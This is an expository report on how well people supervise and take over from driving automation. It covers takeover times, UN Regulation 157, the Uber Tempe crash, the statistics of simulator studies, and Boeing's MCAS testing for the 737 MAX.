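One proposal is for cars to adapt the time budget, meaning how long the driver has to take over, by predicting the driver's takeover time from cameras and sensors in the cabin and adding a suitable buffer. But the prediction depends on the budget, since people take over more slowly when they have more time. This effect may level off at longer budgets. In an experiment with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, the mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. The range of the car's sensors sets a firmer limit. If they detect an obstacle 5 seconds ahead, the car can't give the driver 9 seconds, however accurate its prediction. For this reason Zhang and colleagues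 recommended working on sensors that detect hazards further ahead, or on cars that warn each other, before inventing new kinds of alarm.

### The slowest drivers

A time budget has to be long enough for slow drivers as well as average ones. Most experiments report only a mean and a standard deviation, but if the shape of the distribution is known, these are enough to estimate roughly how long the slowest drivers take. Takeover times are skewed because nobody responds in less than a few tenths of a second, while a few people take very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is skewed in the same way.

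The young drivers who were reading in the first section's example had a mean m of 3.61 seconds. Liang and colleagues give the standard deviation s as 1.79. For a lognormal curve,

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

median = m / √(1 + s²/m²)

Here s²/m² is 0.246, so σ is 0.47 and the median is 3.2 seconds. Any percentile is the median multiplied by e^(zσ), where z is the corresponding point on the standard bell curve. For the 99th percentile, z is 2.33 and the result is 9.6 seconds. About 5% of drivers would take longer than 7 seconds, the time many experiments have allowed, and about 0.8% would take longer than 10.

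The older readers in the same experiment took a mean of 4.33 seconds to resume control, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. By the same calculation, 8% of them would take longer than 7 seconds, and the 99th percentile would be 10.3 seconds.

These drivers had no need to hurry, because they either faced no collision or had at least 15 seconds before one. Some of those who took 9 seconds could surely have taken over in 5. The 5% is therefore an estimate of how many people will be slow when they have no need to hurry, not of how many would crash if they had 7 seconds to take over.

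The lognormal shape of the curve is also an assumption, and it matters a good deal. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about one driver in 5,600 beyond 10 seconds. The lognormal has some support. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was on average 1.123 times the median, close to the 1.116 implied by the curve for the young readers. But this comparison tests the middle of the distribution and provides little evidence about the far end.

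Across 397 of the conditions in the meta-analysis, the mean and standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to slow the slowest drivers even more. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to resume control in light traffic and 3.32 in moderate traffic, with standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.44. The mean rose by 0.7 seconds, but on lognormal curves fitted to these figures, the 99th percentile rises by 2.4 seconds, from 5.6 to 8.0. The experiment allowed only 7 seconds, so the 8.0 is an extrapolation beyond what the researchers could have observed.

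Extrapolation fails altogether for the rarest cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. The curve for the young readers reaches about 24 seconds at that percentile. A sleeping driver may take longer than that or never respond, and a curve fitted to a few dozen people who were awake does not show how often this will happen. Zhang and colleagues therefore declined to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

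### Taking over well

In several of the studies in the meta-analysis, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load braked or steered quickly but hazardously. Warnings that indicated the danger's location did not change the average takeover time, but they could still help a driver steer in the right direction.

Many researchers measure quality by the minimum time to collision, the smallest value of the gap divided by the closing speed during the manoeuvre. A larger minimum means that the car stayed further from a crash, but it can also result from abrupt braking. For example, suppose two drivers approach a stationary lorry at 100 km/h with a time budget of 12 seconds. One brakes as hard as possible after 2 seconds, when the lorry is still 278 metres away. The minimum time to collision is 10 seconds, but the car behind may have run into the back. The other driver checks the mirror, waits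 for a gap and moves out smoothly with 3 seconds to spare. The minimum is then only 3 seconds, although most passengers would rather be in the second car. Liang and colleagues report a similar objection from Radlmayr and colleagues, that drivers often achieve a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly.

Researchers can find other problems by measuring sideways acceleration, how much the steering angle varies and how far the car strays from the middle of its lane. A driver who turns too far and has to correct several times will do badly on these measures even if no other car is near. Gentle steering does not prove that a driver is safe, because someone who has not noticed a lorry ahead also steers gently.

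Crashes are the clearest outcome, but experiments are usually too small to measure how often they happen. Many takeover studies have about 20 participants. If none of the 20 crashes, the true crash rate in that scenario could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Experimenters can use a harsher scenario to cause more crashes, but the rate they measure then describes only the harsher scenario.

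Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature and found no agreed standard. They warn that studies using different indicators can reach opposite conclusions about the same question. It would be sensible to report at least one measure of closeness to a crash, at least one of control, and the number of drivers who failed to respond.

The first seconds after the driver takes the wheel are particularly hard to judge. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier findings that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. A driver can be holding the wheel and looking straight ahead without knowing how fast the next car is approaching. Even with several physiological signals, one earlier attempt to classify control as good or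 bad within the first three seconds scored 64% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms.

Sun and colleagues model the driver as someone who misjudges distances, overreacts to objects that grow quickly in view, and acts after a delay. Their program adjusts the size of these errors as it observes the driver's steering and braking. With 41 participants, it anticipated more of the hazardous takeovers than versions that did not adjust, and did so earlier. If this works on the road, a car could keep assisting a driver who has taken control but is not yet managing well, so the driver would not be the only fallback during that period.

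### The ten-second rule

Under UN Regulation No. 157, the car must wait ten seconds before it starts to stop because the driver hasn't responded, but it may start at once after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee the driver ten seconds, though people sometimes read it that way.

Ten seconds is a reasonable time to wait for a driver who is awake to respond. By the lognormal estimate, 99% of the young readers would respond within 9.6 seconds, and the driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. Ten seconds leaves less margin as a time budget. A driver who takes 3.6 seconds to respond and needs a 6-second buffer uses nearly all of it, and one who takes 7 seconds would need 13 seconds with the same buffer.

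In an unplanned event, the time a driver has to respond depends on when the car detects the problem. The Regulation requires sensors that reach at least 90 metres ahead in a car designed for 100 km/h and 150 metres in one designed for 130 km/h. At those speeds, the car covers these distances in 3.2 and 4.2 seconds. If an obstacle first becomes visible at that range, few drivers could look up, understand the situation and steer in time, and the Regulation does not rely on them to do so. The required ranges assume that the car itself brakes at 5 metres per second squared. When a collision is imminent, the car must brake harder or, if it can, swerve. Better sensors and maps can give the driver more warning, but the Regulation does not guarantee it.

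The Regulation also defines when a takeover has happened. During a takeover request, the driver can switch the system off by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Holding the wheel is enough if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, which it may judge from the driver's gaze at the road or mirrors or from the direction of the head. In the table of invented times, the driver could have been in charge after 1.7 seconds, more than a second before any deliberate input. The legal test therefore relies on the two signs that Sun and colleagues describe as weak evidence of a safe takeover.

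Other provisions ease the transition. The car may gradually withdraw its steering support, and it must leave emergency braking on. It may also weaken or block a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, which could stop a startled driver from swerving into the next lane.

### When nobody responds

The car has to check that the driver is available before a takeover becomes necessary. It must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. It also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movement, or touching the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must request a takeover.

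Suppose a driver loses consciousness at 100 km/h just after the car has confirmed that they are available. The car may take 30 seconds to detect that they are not, warn for 15 seconds and wait 10 seconds after the request. It then needs about 7 seconds to stop. Together, these limits let the car travel about 1.6 kilometres in a little over a minute with nobody able to take over. A good monitoring system would detect closed eyes much sooner, and the Regulation allows the car to treat the driver as unavailable at any time. The driver's absence does harm only if the automation also encounters something it cannot handle before the car stops.

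When the car escalates an unanswered request to take over, it must add a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration, unless it is stationary. When the minimum risk manoeuvre begins, the signals change again to show urgency, and the car may brake sharply for a moment to rouse the driver. A car that can change lanes on its own must normally wait three seconds before it starts to do so. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The hazard lights stay on, the car does not move again without a person's input, and the driver cannot reactivate the automation until the engine is next started. These details follow the 2023 text. GlobalAutoRegs lists a later supplement, adopted in June 2025, that limits where cars may make routine lane changes.

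The car must record every takeover request and its cause, every driver override and every minimum risk manoeuvre. These records could fill the largest gap in the laboratory evidence, because they include drivers who never responded and come from people who had no reason to expect a request that day. They will be less useful for timing, because the United Nations requires timestamps to be precise only to the second. A takeover logged as 3 seconds may have lasted anywhere between 2 and 4.

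## Failures that give no warning

A takeover request at least alerts the driver to a problem. In a silent failure, such as the misread lane markings in the motorway example, the driver has to notice the error unaided while the car's displays look normal.

### Why supervisors miss them

Attention fades over a long watch. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour when little happens on a display. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) traces the same concern to research by Mackworth in 1950.

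Supervisors also stop expecting failures that hardly ever happen. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Psychologists use the term automation complacency for watching a system too little, usually because it has rarely failed. Looking away does no harm on almost every trip, and a driver who has seen a car handle a junction correctly five hundred times has good reason to expect the same next time, even though the term suggests a fault of character.

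A supervisor may even see the hazard and leave it to the machine. At first, a driver can't tell whether the car will brake late or not at all. A driver who expects it to brake may wait until it is too late to steer away.

People supervising automation can miss a failure within minutes. Cabrall and colleagues had 91 students use a driving simulator for less than three minutes while repeating numbers shown on a laptop beside them. Some drove by hand, and others supervised automation that the researchers had programmed to run into a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle. The supervisors looked away more than the manual drivers and more often failed to respond to the obstacles. These misses came after only one or two minutes, so long monitoring cannot explain them. But each group had only about 13 students, and the laptop task was meant to distract them, so the results are a poor guide to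 how often people miss failures on the road.

### Watching without acting

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments for *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automation, the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the two experiments that supplied the main result, 21 of 76 drivers crashed into the object with their eyes on it. They had all been told about the system's limitations and their duty to supervise it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel.

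*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed video of the same 76 drivers. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation, and the car followed another at up to 70 km/h. Drivers could first see the object from a crest, about 11 seconds before they reached it. The car ahead then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might not handle objects in the lane, so an engineer would call this a known limitation rather than a malfunction. The driver had the same task in either case.

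| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 |
| Object was a stationary car | 30 | 8 |
| Object was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Keeping hands on the wheel had no detectable effect on the crash rate or on when drivers began to steer. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered, and none of them braked. High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at about the same time, more than 7 seconds before reaching the object. The typical low-trust driver then steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. The high-trust drivers had noticed something odd, but many were slow to act.

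The result for trust is less clear than it looks in the table. The researchers asked about trust after the event, and a driver who has just hit something has a reason to say they expected the car to stop. Among the drivers who avoided the object, those with high trust steered only slightly later than those with low trust, so most of the average delay came from the drivers who crashed. More than half of the high-trust drivers (25 of 46) avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association rather than a cause.

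With 76 drivers, the 28% crash rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. There was no other traffic, the stationary car was a balloon, and a test leader sat in the back, so some drivers may have felt safer than they would on a road. All 76 were supervising automation, so we can't tell from this test how many would have crashed driving themselves. But the test shows that a driver can have their eyes on the hazard and their hands on the wheel and still not act in time.

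Keeping a hand on the wheel may help with other failures. In the simulator experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, supervisors with a hand on the wheel responded better than those without, perhaps because holding the wheel kept them partly involved in driving while they were busy with a laptop. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver holding the wheel might also correct a sudden steering error by reflex. A garbage bag in the lane would not trigger this reflex, because it does not jolt the wheel.

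### Training and reminders

If drivers expect too much of the automation, it seems sensible to tell them more about what it can't do. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) told 96 drivers in training that the car's steering system was either more or less capable. The system's actual capability also varied, so the description was wrong for some drivers. The drivers first drove on public roads, then on a test track, where the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that another car had hidden from view.

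On public roads, drivers who had heard the more favourable description took their hands off the wheel more often, regardless of what the car could do. But neither the training nor the car's capability measurably affected how quickly drivers responded to the surprise. With about 24 drivers for each combination of training and capability, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The results give little support to a safety case that relies on telling drivers to be careful.

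Reminders have a different weakness, which takes longer to appear. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,858 reminders from 1,233 trips by 14 drivers who were new to partial automation and had a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car used steering force to check whether the driver was holding the wheel. If not, it displayed a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

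As the month went on, the drivers responded to reminders faster and let fewer of them escalate, but they also looked away from the road more, spent more time on other activities and triggered more first-stage reminders. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car issued a reminder. Mueller and colleagues also conclude that if drivers learn a system's rules this readily, stricter rules could teach them safer habits.

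The sample was small, and the cars ran software from 2021 and 2022 that did not use the cabin camera to monitor the driver. Monitoring the driver's eyes would make it harder to read a phone between reminders. Eye monitoring would have found nothing wrong in the last seconds before the test-track crashes, when the drivers were looking straight ahead. Many had given some warning, though, by looking away earlier in the drive. Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay in charge.

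### When a more reliable machine is more dangerous

The part of the first section's sum that deals with silent failures can be written on its own:

harm rate = failure rate × probability that the person does not recover it

Suppose that a machine fails once per 100 hours and its supervisor recovers from 99.9% of the failures. The harm rate is 1/100 × 0.001, or 1 per 100,000 hours. Engineers then make the machine ten times as reliable, so that it fails once per 1,000 hours, but the supervisor, now out of practice, recovers from only 97% of the failures. The harm rate triples to 1/1,000 × 0.03, or 3 per 100,000 hours, because the supervisor misses thirty times as large a share of the failures. To keep the harm rate where it was, the supervisor would have had to recover from 99%.

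The next table continues the example with more invented numbers.

| Hours between failures | Share the person misses | Harms per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.9 |

If people working without the machine caused 15 harms per million hours, the first version would be safer than they are, the next two would be more dangerous, and the last two would be safer again. A company that tested only the first version and assumed that every improvement made it safer would wrongly believe that the second and third versions were also safer than people.

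*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) applies this reasoning to test cars with a safety driver, whose job is to catch the car's mistakes. The safety driver stays alert when the car makes a mistake every few minutes, and the main risks are a wrong response and eventual tiredness. As mistakes become infrequent, the driver loses focus while the car still fails often enough to be dangerous. Koopman calls this stage the "valley of degraded supervision".

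Further reliability restores safety in two ways. The car may detect most of its own failures early enough to request a takeover, which turns silent failures into announced ones, or it may fail so rarely that the supervisor hardly matters. At worst the supervisor misses every failure, so the harm rate in the model can't exceed the failure rate. A car that fails less than once in about 67,000 hours therefore stays below a benchmark of 15 harms per million hours, however inattentive its supervisor is.

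A system has a valley only if the supervisor's performance falls steeply enough as the machine becomes more reliable, and a steeper fall makes the valley deeper. If the share of missed failures only doubled each time the machine became ten times as reliable, every improvement would reduce harm. Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical, and safety falls below that of an ordinary car with a human driver only in the worse of their two cases. The type of failure also matters, because a supervisor may catch a slow drift out of the lane much more often than a sudden swerve, even if both happen equally often.

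Koopman and Osyk recommend stricter supervision as cars move from immature to moderately mature, even though a company might expect to relax it as its cars improve. They want evidence that the supervisor is alert and able to respond in time, that the response works, and that a person can manage the car's pattern of failures.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

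| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, but the system classifies her as a vehicle. The car is travelling at 71 km/h. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane. |
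| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, partly in the car's path. The system plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible. The system suppresses braking for one second. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. The car is travelling at 63 km/h. |
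| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes. |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently without need, and they relied on the operator to act during that second. But the car gave no alert when the delay began, and the operator got no warning until a fifth of a second before impact.

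The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On her first pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

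The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's poor risk management and weak oversight of its operators contributed to the crash. She began streaming before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not fade during the drive. If complacency explains her distraction, she had probably learned from earlier uneventful trips that she could look away.

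The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That is plausible for someone who was ready to intervene, but it calls for some caution because more than a quarter of the drivers in the Volvo experiments saw the obstacle and still hit it. Uber's operators, however, had at least three weeks of training, including practice with dummy pedestrians.

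Uber had also removed two other protections. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off in automated mode because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In simulations by Volvo, this system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the others. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but British researchers who recreated the crash on a closed course also found that the system prevented the impact or greatly reduced the impact speed.

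About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had mainly taken notes on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that the operator could easily do this with a new tablet. If two people each miss 10% of failures independently, only 1% of failures get past both. In practice a second person would help less than this, because two bored people may chat or rely on each other. But the NTSB thought a second person could also have reminded the operator of her job.

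Uber's managers rarely reviewed the camera recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, in less than a year they identified 18 operators who broke the phone rule. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that alerts both the operator and a manager when the operator looks away for several seconds.

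### Measuring missed failures

A missed failure that does no harm usually leaves no record. Companies log when safety drivers step in, but these logs omit every failure the driver didn't notice. To measure the share of failures that people miss, researchers have to know when each one occurred, which is simplest if they cause the failures themselves.

Planted faults let researchers count misses directly, but each person can be truly surprised only once. After the surprise in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, so a second fault would have tested people who were expecting it. Researchers therefore need a new driver for almost every observation, and confirming a high recovery rate takes many observations. If 100 drivers each face one planted fault and all recover, the true miss rate could still be as high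 as 3%, at 95% confidence. An experiment of that size could not distinguish between the two supervisors in the worked example. Showing that people miss no more than 0.1% of faults would take about 3,000 drivers with no misses.

Faults planted in experiments also come far sooner than real ones would. A driver who meets one after 30 minutes has had much less time to become complacent than one whose car fails every 1,000 hours, so experiments may underestimate the share of faults that drivers miss. The artificial setting may have the opposite effect if drivers assume that nobody would let them come to harm.

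In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, several drivers did not brake for the slow vehicle and left the cruise control to slow the car. An observer cannot tell from the missing brake input alone whether a driver overlooked the vehicle or correctly judged that the car would slow enough on its own. Trust questionnaires don't resolve the ambiguity, because the drivers' stated trust did not change significantly after the surprise, even though they had become more watchful.

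Cameras can record people's gaze for months without disturbing their work. Gaze records are good for finding people who could not have seen a failure, such as the operator in Tempe, but they are poor evidence that someone who is looking would act. They can still help predict risk. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues, in which about 70% of the drivers who crashed in the test-track conflict had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the half hour before it. An unusually fixed gaze at the centre of the road was also a sign of risk, so a monitor that scores drivers only on looking ahead may give some dangerous drivers high scores.

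Researchers can measure how attention fades by planting faults and comparing the share that drivers detect after, for example, 10 minutes and two hours. One fault alerts a driver to the next, so each time point needs a separate group. If the true miss rate rose from 10% to 20%, a study with 100 drivers in each group would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the increase. The result would also apply only to a single session, whereas a safety driver on a nightly shift or a commuter who has used the same system for a year has had far longer to learn that nothing usually goes wrong.

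## Designing simulator studies and judging what they show

Suppose the maker of the lane keeping car uses a simulator to test how often drivers would recover if the car misread the markings at some roadworks and steered towards the cones. The results will depend on which failures the researchers choose, who sits in the driver's seat and what that person expects to happen.

### Choosing the failures

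The failures simulated in a study should come from a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it could do. Without one, researchers may test whatever is easiest to program. A dead camera is easy to simulate, but the car would probably detect the fault and ask the driver to take over. A car that misreads road markings fails without warning the driver, which is more dangerous and harder to reproduce.

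NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 guide to reviewing control rooms, has detailed rules for choosing test scenarios. It expects designers to test the human actions and accident sequences that contribute most to the plant's risk. The tests should include failed alarms and displays, and a sudden rush of signals after a quiet spell. Designers should not favour textbook accidents or scenarios they expect to end well.

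One of the NRC's examples is a burst tube in a steam generator when the radiation monitors have also failed. The tube leaks radioactive water into a normally clean circuit, which the monitors would usually detect. Without them, the operators see only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Their procedures may help them treat the symptoms, but they have to work out for themselves what has happened. A driver has a similar problem where old and new lane markings overlap, because the car's first movement towards the cones may look like a correct response to the roadworks.

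### The people and what they expect

Participants should resemble the people who will do the job. The NRC wants licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers, and advises against using members of the design organisation, crews known to be good, or people who took part in earlier evaluations. Car researchers are often less strict. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies and found that many used convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit.

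Training should also match what real operators get. The NRC wants participants to practise until their performance is stable, as experienced staff's would be, but not to rehearse the test scenarios. A car buyer, by contrast, may get only a short explanation from the dealer. In most studies Soares and colleagues reviewed, participants had a few minutes of practice, which usually included handing control to the car and taking it back. This helps them get used to the simulator, but it also means they have just rehearsed the task the researchers want to measure.

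The first failure should follow a long uneventful drive, since complacency takes time to develop. But long drives require a lot of simulator time. If 300 drivers each spend two hours in the simulator to experience one failure, the study takes 600 hours, or 100 six-hour working days.

The failure should also be a surprise. The researchers might describe the session as a study of comfort and explain its real purpose afterwards. Even then, participants know that someone is watching, and the NRC warns that they may try harder than usual or guess what the testers want. Testers can also give hints without meaning to, so the NRC recommends standard instructions for participants and training for the testers.

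Later trials with the same driver measure practised responses. They are still useful for comparing two warnings, as long as half the drivers receive each warning first. But averaging later trials with the first makes drivers look better prepared than they are.

### Fixing the pass mark

Researchers should decide what counts as a pass before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose the measure that looks best, or repeat a failed test until the design passes. A design that fails half the time has a 7 in 8 chance of passing at least one of three attempts. The NRC therefore wants designers to name the pass/fail measures for each scenario in advance and to keep them separate from diagnostic measures, which help explain why something went wrong. It also wants a margin of error, since performance may vary more in real operation than in the tests.

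The pass mark may be an engineering requirement, such as a time limit, or the performance of an existing system. It may also come from several earlier systems or from expert judgement. A comparison with an existing system is the closest to asking whether automation is as safe as the operator it replaces, but it can be difficult to interpret. John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, writing in the NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), reports that validation teams struggle to decide when such a comparison is fair and how large a difference should worry them. (The NEA is the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body.)

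For the lane keeping car, a second group could drive past the same cones by hand. But this group would never experience a software error, so comparing the two groups' crash rates would exaggerate the danger of automation if the error is rare on real roads. The simulator can help estimate what share of silent failures people miss, but researchers need other evidence for how often such failures happen.

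### How many participants

Suppose every driver in the study recovers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that none of n drivers fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a study has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is close to 3 ÷ n for large n. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one such study in 20 would have no failures.

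| Participants, none of whom fails | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single failure raises the bound from 14% to about 22% for 20 people, and from 1% to about 1.6% for 300.

Researchers cannot get round this by giving 20 drivers 15 failures each. The 300 results are not independent, because a driver who responds well once will probably do so again. A common correction for m trials per person is

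effective sample size = n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' results) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.3, the 300 trials are worth about 58 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 5% instead of 1%. Even this is too favourable as an estimate of how people respond to a surprise, since 14 of each driver's 15 trials were practised ones.

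Comparing two groups takes even more people. If 10% of drivers fail with one design and 5% with another, a study needs about 430 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 30% and 10%, about 60 in each group are enough. An ordinary simulator study can therefore expose a serious weakness, but it can't show that failures are rare.

### Whether people behave as they would on the road

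These calculations assume that people in a simulator behave as they would at work. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, use Blaauw's (1982) distinction between physical validity, which is how closely the simulator's layout, controls and movement match the real vehicle's, and behavioural validity, which is how closely people's behaviour in the simulator matches their behaviour in the real vehicle. A simulator may look and move exactly like a car and still have poor behavioural validity if the people in it aren't afraid of crashing.

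Behavioural validity can be absolute or relative. Suppose drivers on the road take over in 2 seconds with one warning and 3 with another. A simulator in which they also take 2 and 3 seconds has absolute validity for this comparison, because it reproduces the size of the effect. If they take 3 and 4.5 seconds, it has only relative validity, because it reproduces the direction and order. Relative validity is enough for choosing the better warning. Researchers need absolute validity to set a time budget in seconds or estimate what share of drivers would crash.

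Eriksson and colleagues compared 26 people in a fixed simulator built from a complete Jaguar cab with 12 who drove a Tesla on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. In both settings, a recorded voice told drivers when to resume control and when automation was available.

| Median time in seconds | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| To return to manual control | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| To hand control to the automation | 4.20 | 3.18 |

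People took about a second and a half longer to return to manual control in the simulator than on the motorway. Eriksson and colleagues concluded that the simulator lacked absolute validity, but they considered the evidence for relative validity strong, mainly because the simulator and motorway times had a correlation of 0.97.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before comparing them. Suppose four drivers take 2, 3, 4 and 9 seconds in a simulator, and the four drivers matched with them take 8, 3, 2 and 2 seconds on the road. The correlation is −0.62, so drivers who are slow in one place tend to be matched with drivers who are quick in the other. Sorting the road times into 2, 2, 3 and 8 raises the correlation to 0.99. A correlation between sorted times can show that two distributions have a similar shape,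 here many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that the simulator puts people or conditions in the right order.

The median time to return to manual control was the longer of the two handover times in the simulator but slightly the shorter on the motorway. The motorway difference is only a tenth of a second and may be due to chance, so the study neither establishes relative validity nor rules it out.

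The two groups also had different controls and different experience. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen, whereas the Tesla drivers could push a stalk, brake or steer. Only the Tesla drivers had experience with driver assistance, because the insurance required extra training. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge these differences but attribute most of the gap to the driving environment, because earlier studies of in-car tasks had found effects of a similar size.

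The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, about 24 in roughly 20 minutes of driving, and none was urgent. The researchers wanted to take many measurements from each person and reduce the effect of novelty, which is sensible for studying planned handovers. The results provide little evidence about how a driver would respond to one unexpected request after an hour of reading.

It is unclear whether a more realistic simulator would give different results. Zhang and colleagues found that a simulator's fidelity, or realism, made no difference to mean takeover times. Soares and colleagues associated low-fidelity simulators with shorter takeover times and fewer crashes, but they compared clusters of studies that shared several features. The studies with low-fidelity simulators also tended to be simpler experiments in which drivers had no other task, so either the simulator or the simpler experiment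 could explain the better results. Only eight of the 36 studies reported a crash rate. To isolate the effect of fidelity, researchers would have to run the same scenario with comparable drivers in two simulators that differ in fidelity.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a realistic simulator can mislead if the scenario leaves out part of the failure, as Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX did. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

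The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up when the plane flew at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted if either of two sensors measured too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To prevent this, they had to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches.

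The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested an unintended activation of MCAS in an engineering simulator, by moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing told the investigators that it was interested in the pilots' response whatever the cause, so it did not simulate the faults that could lead to an activation.

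In both accidents, a false sensor reading activated MCAS and set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook, which is a stall warning, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots had to decide which problem to deal with first while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had assumed, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", the second of four levels from minor to catastrophic. The level determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training.

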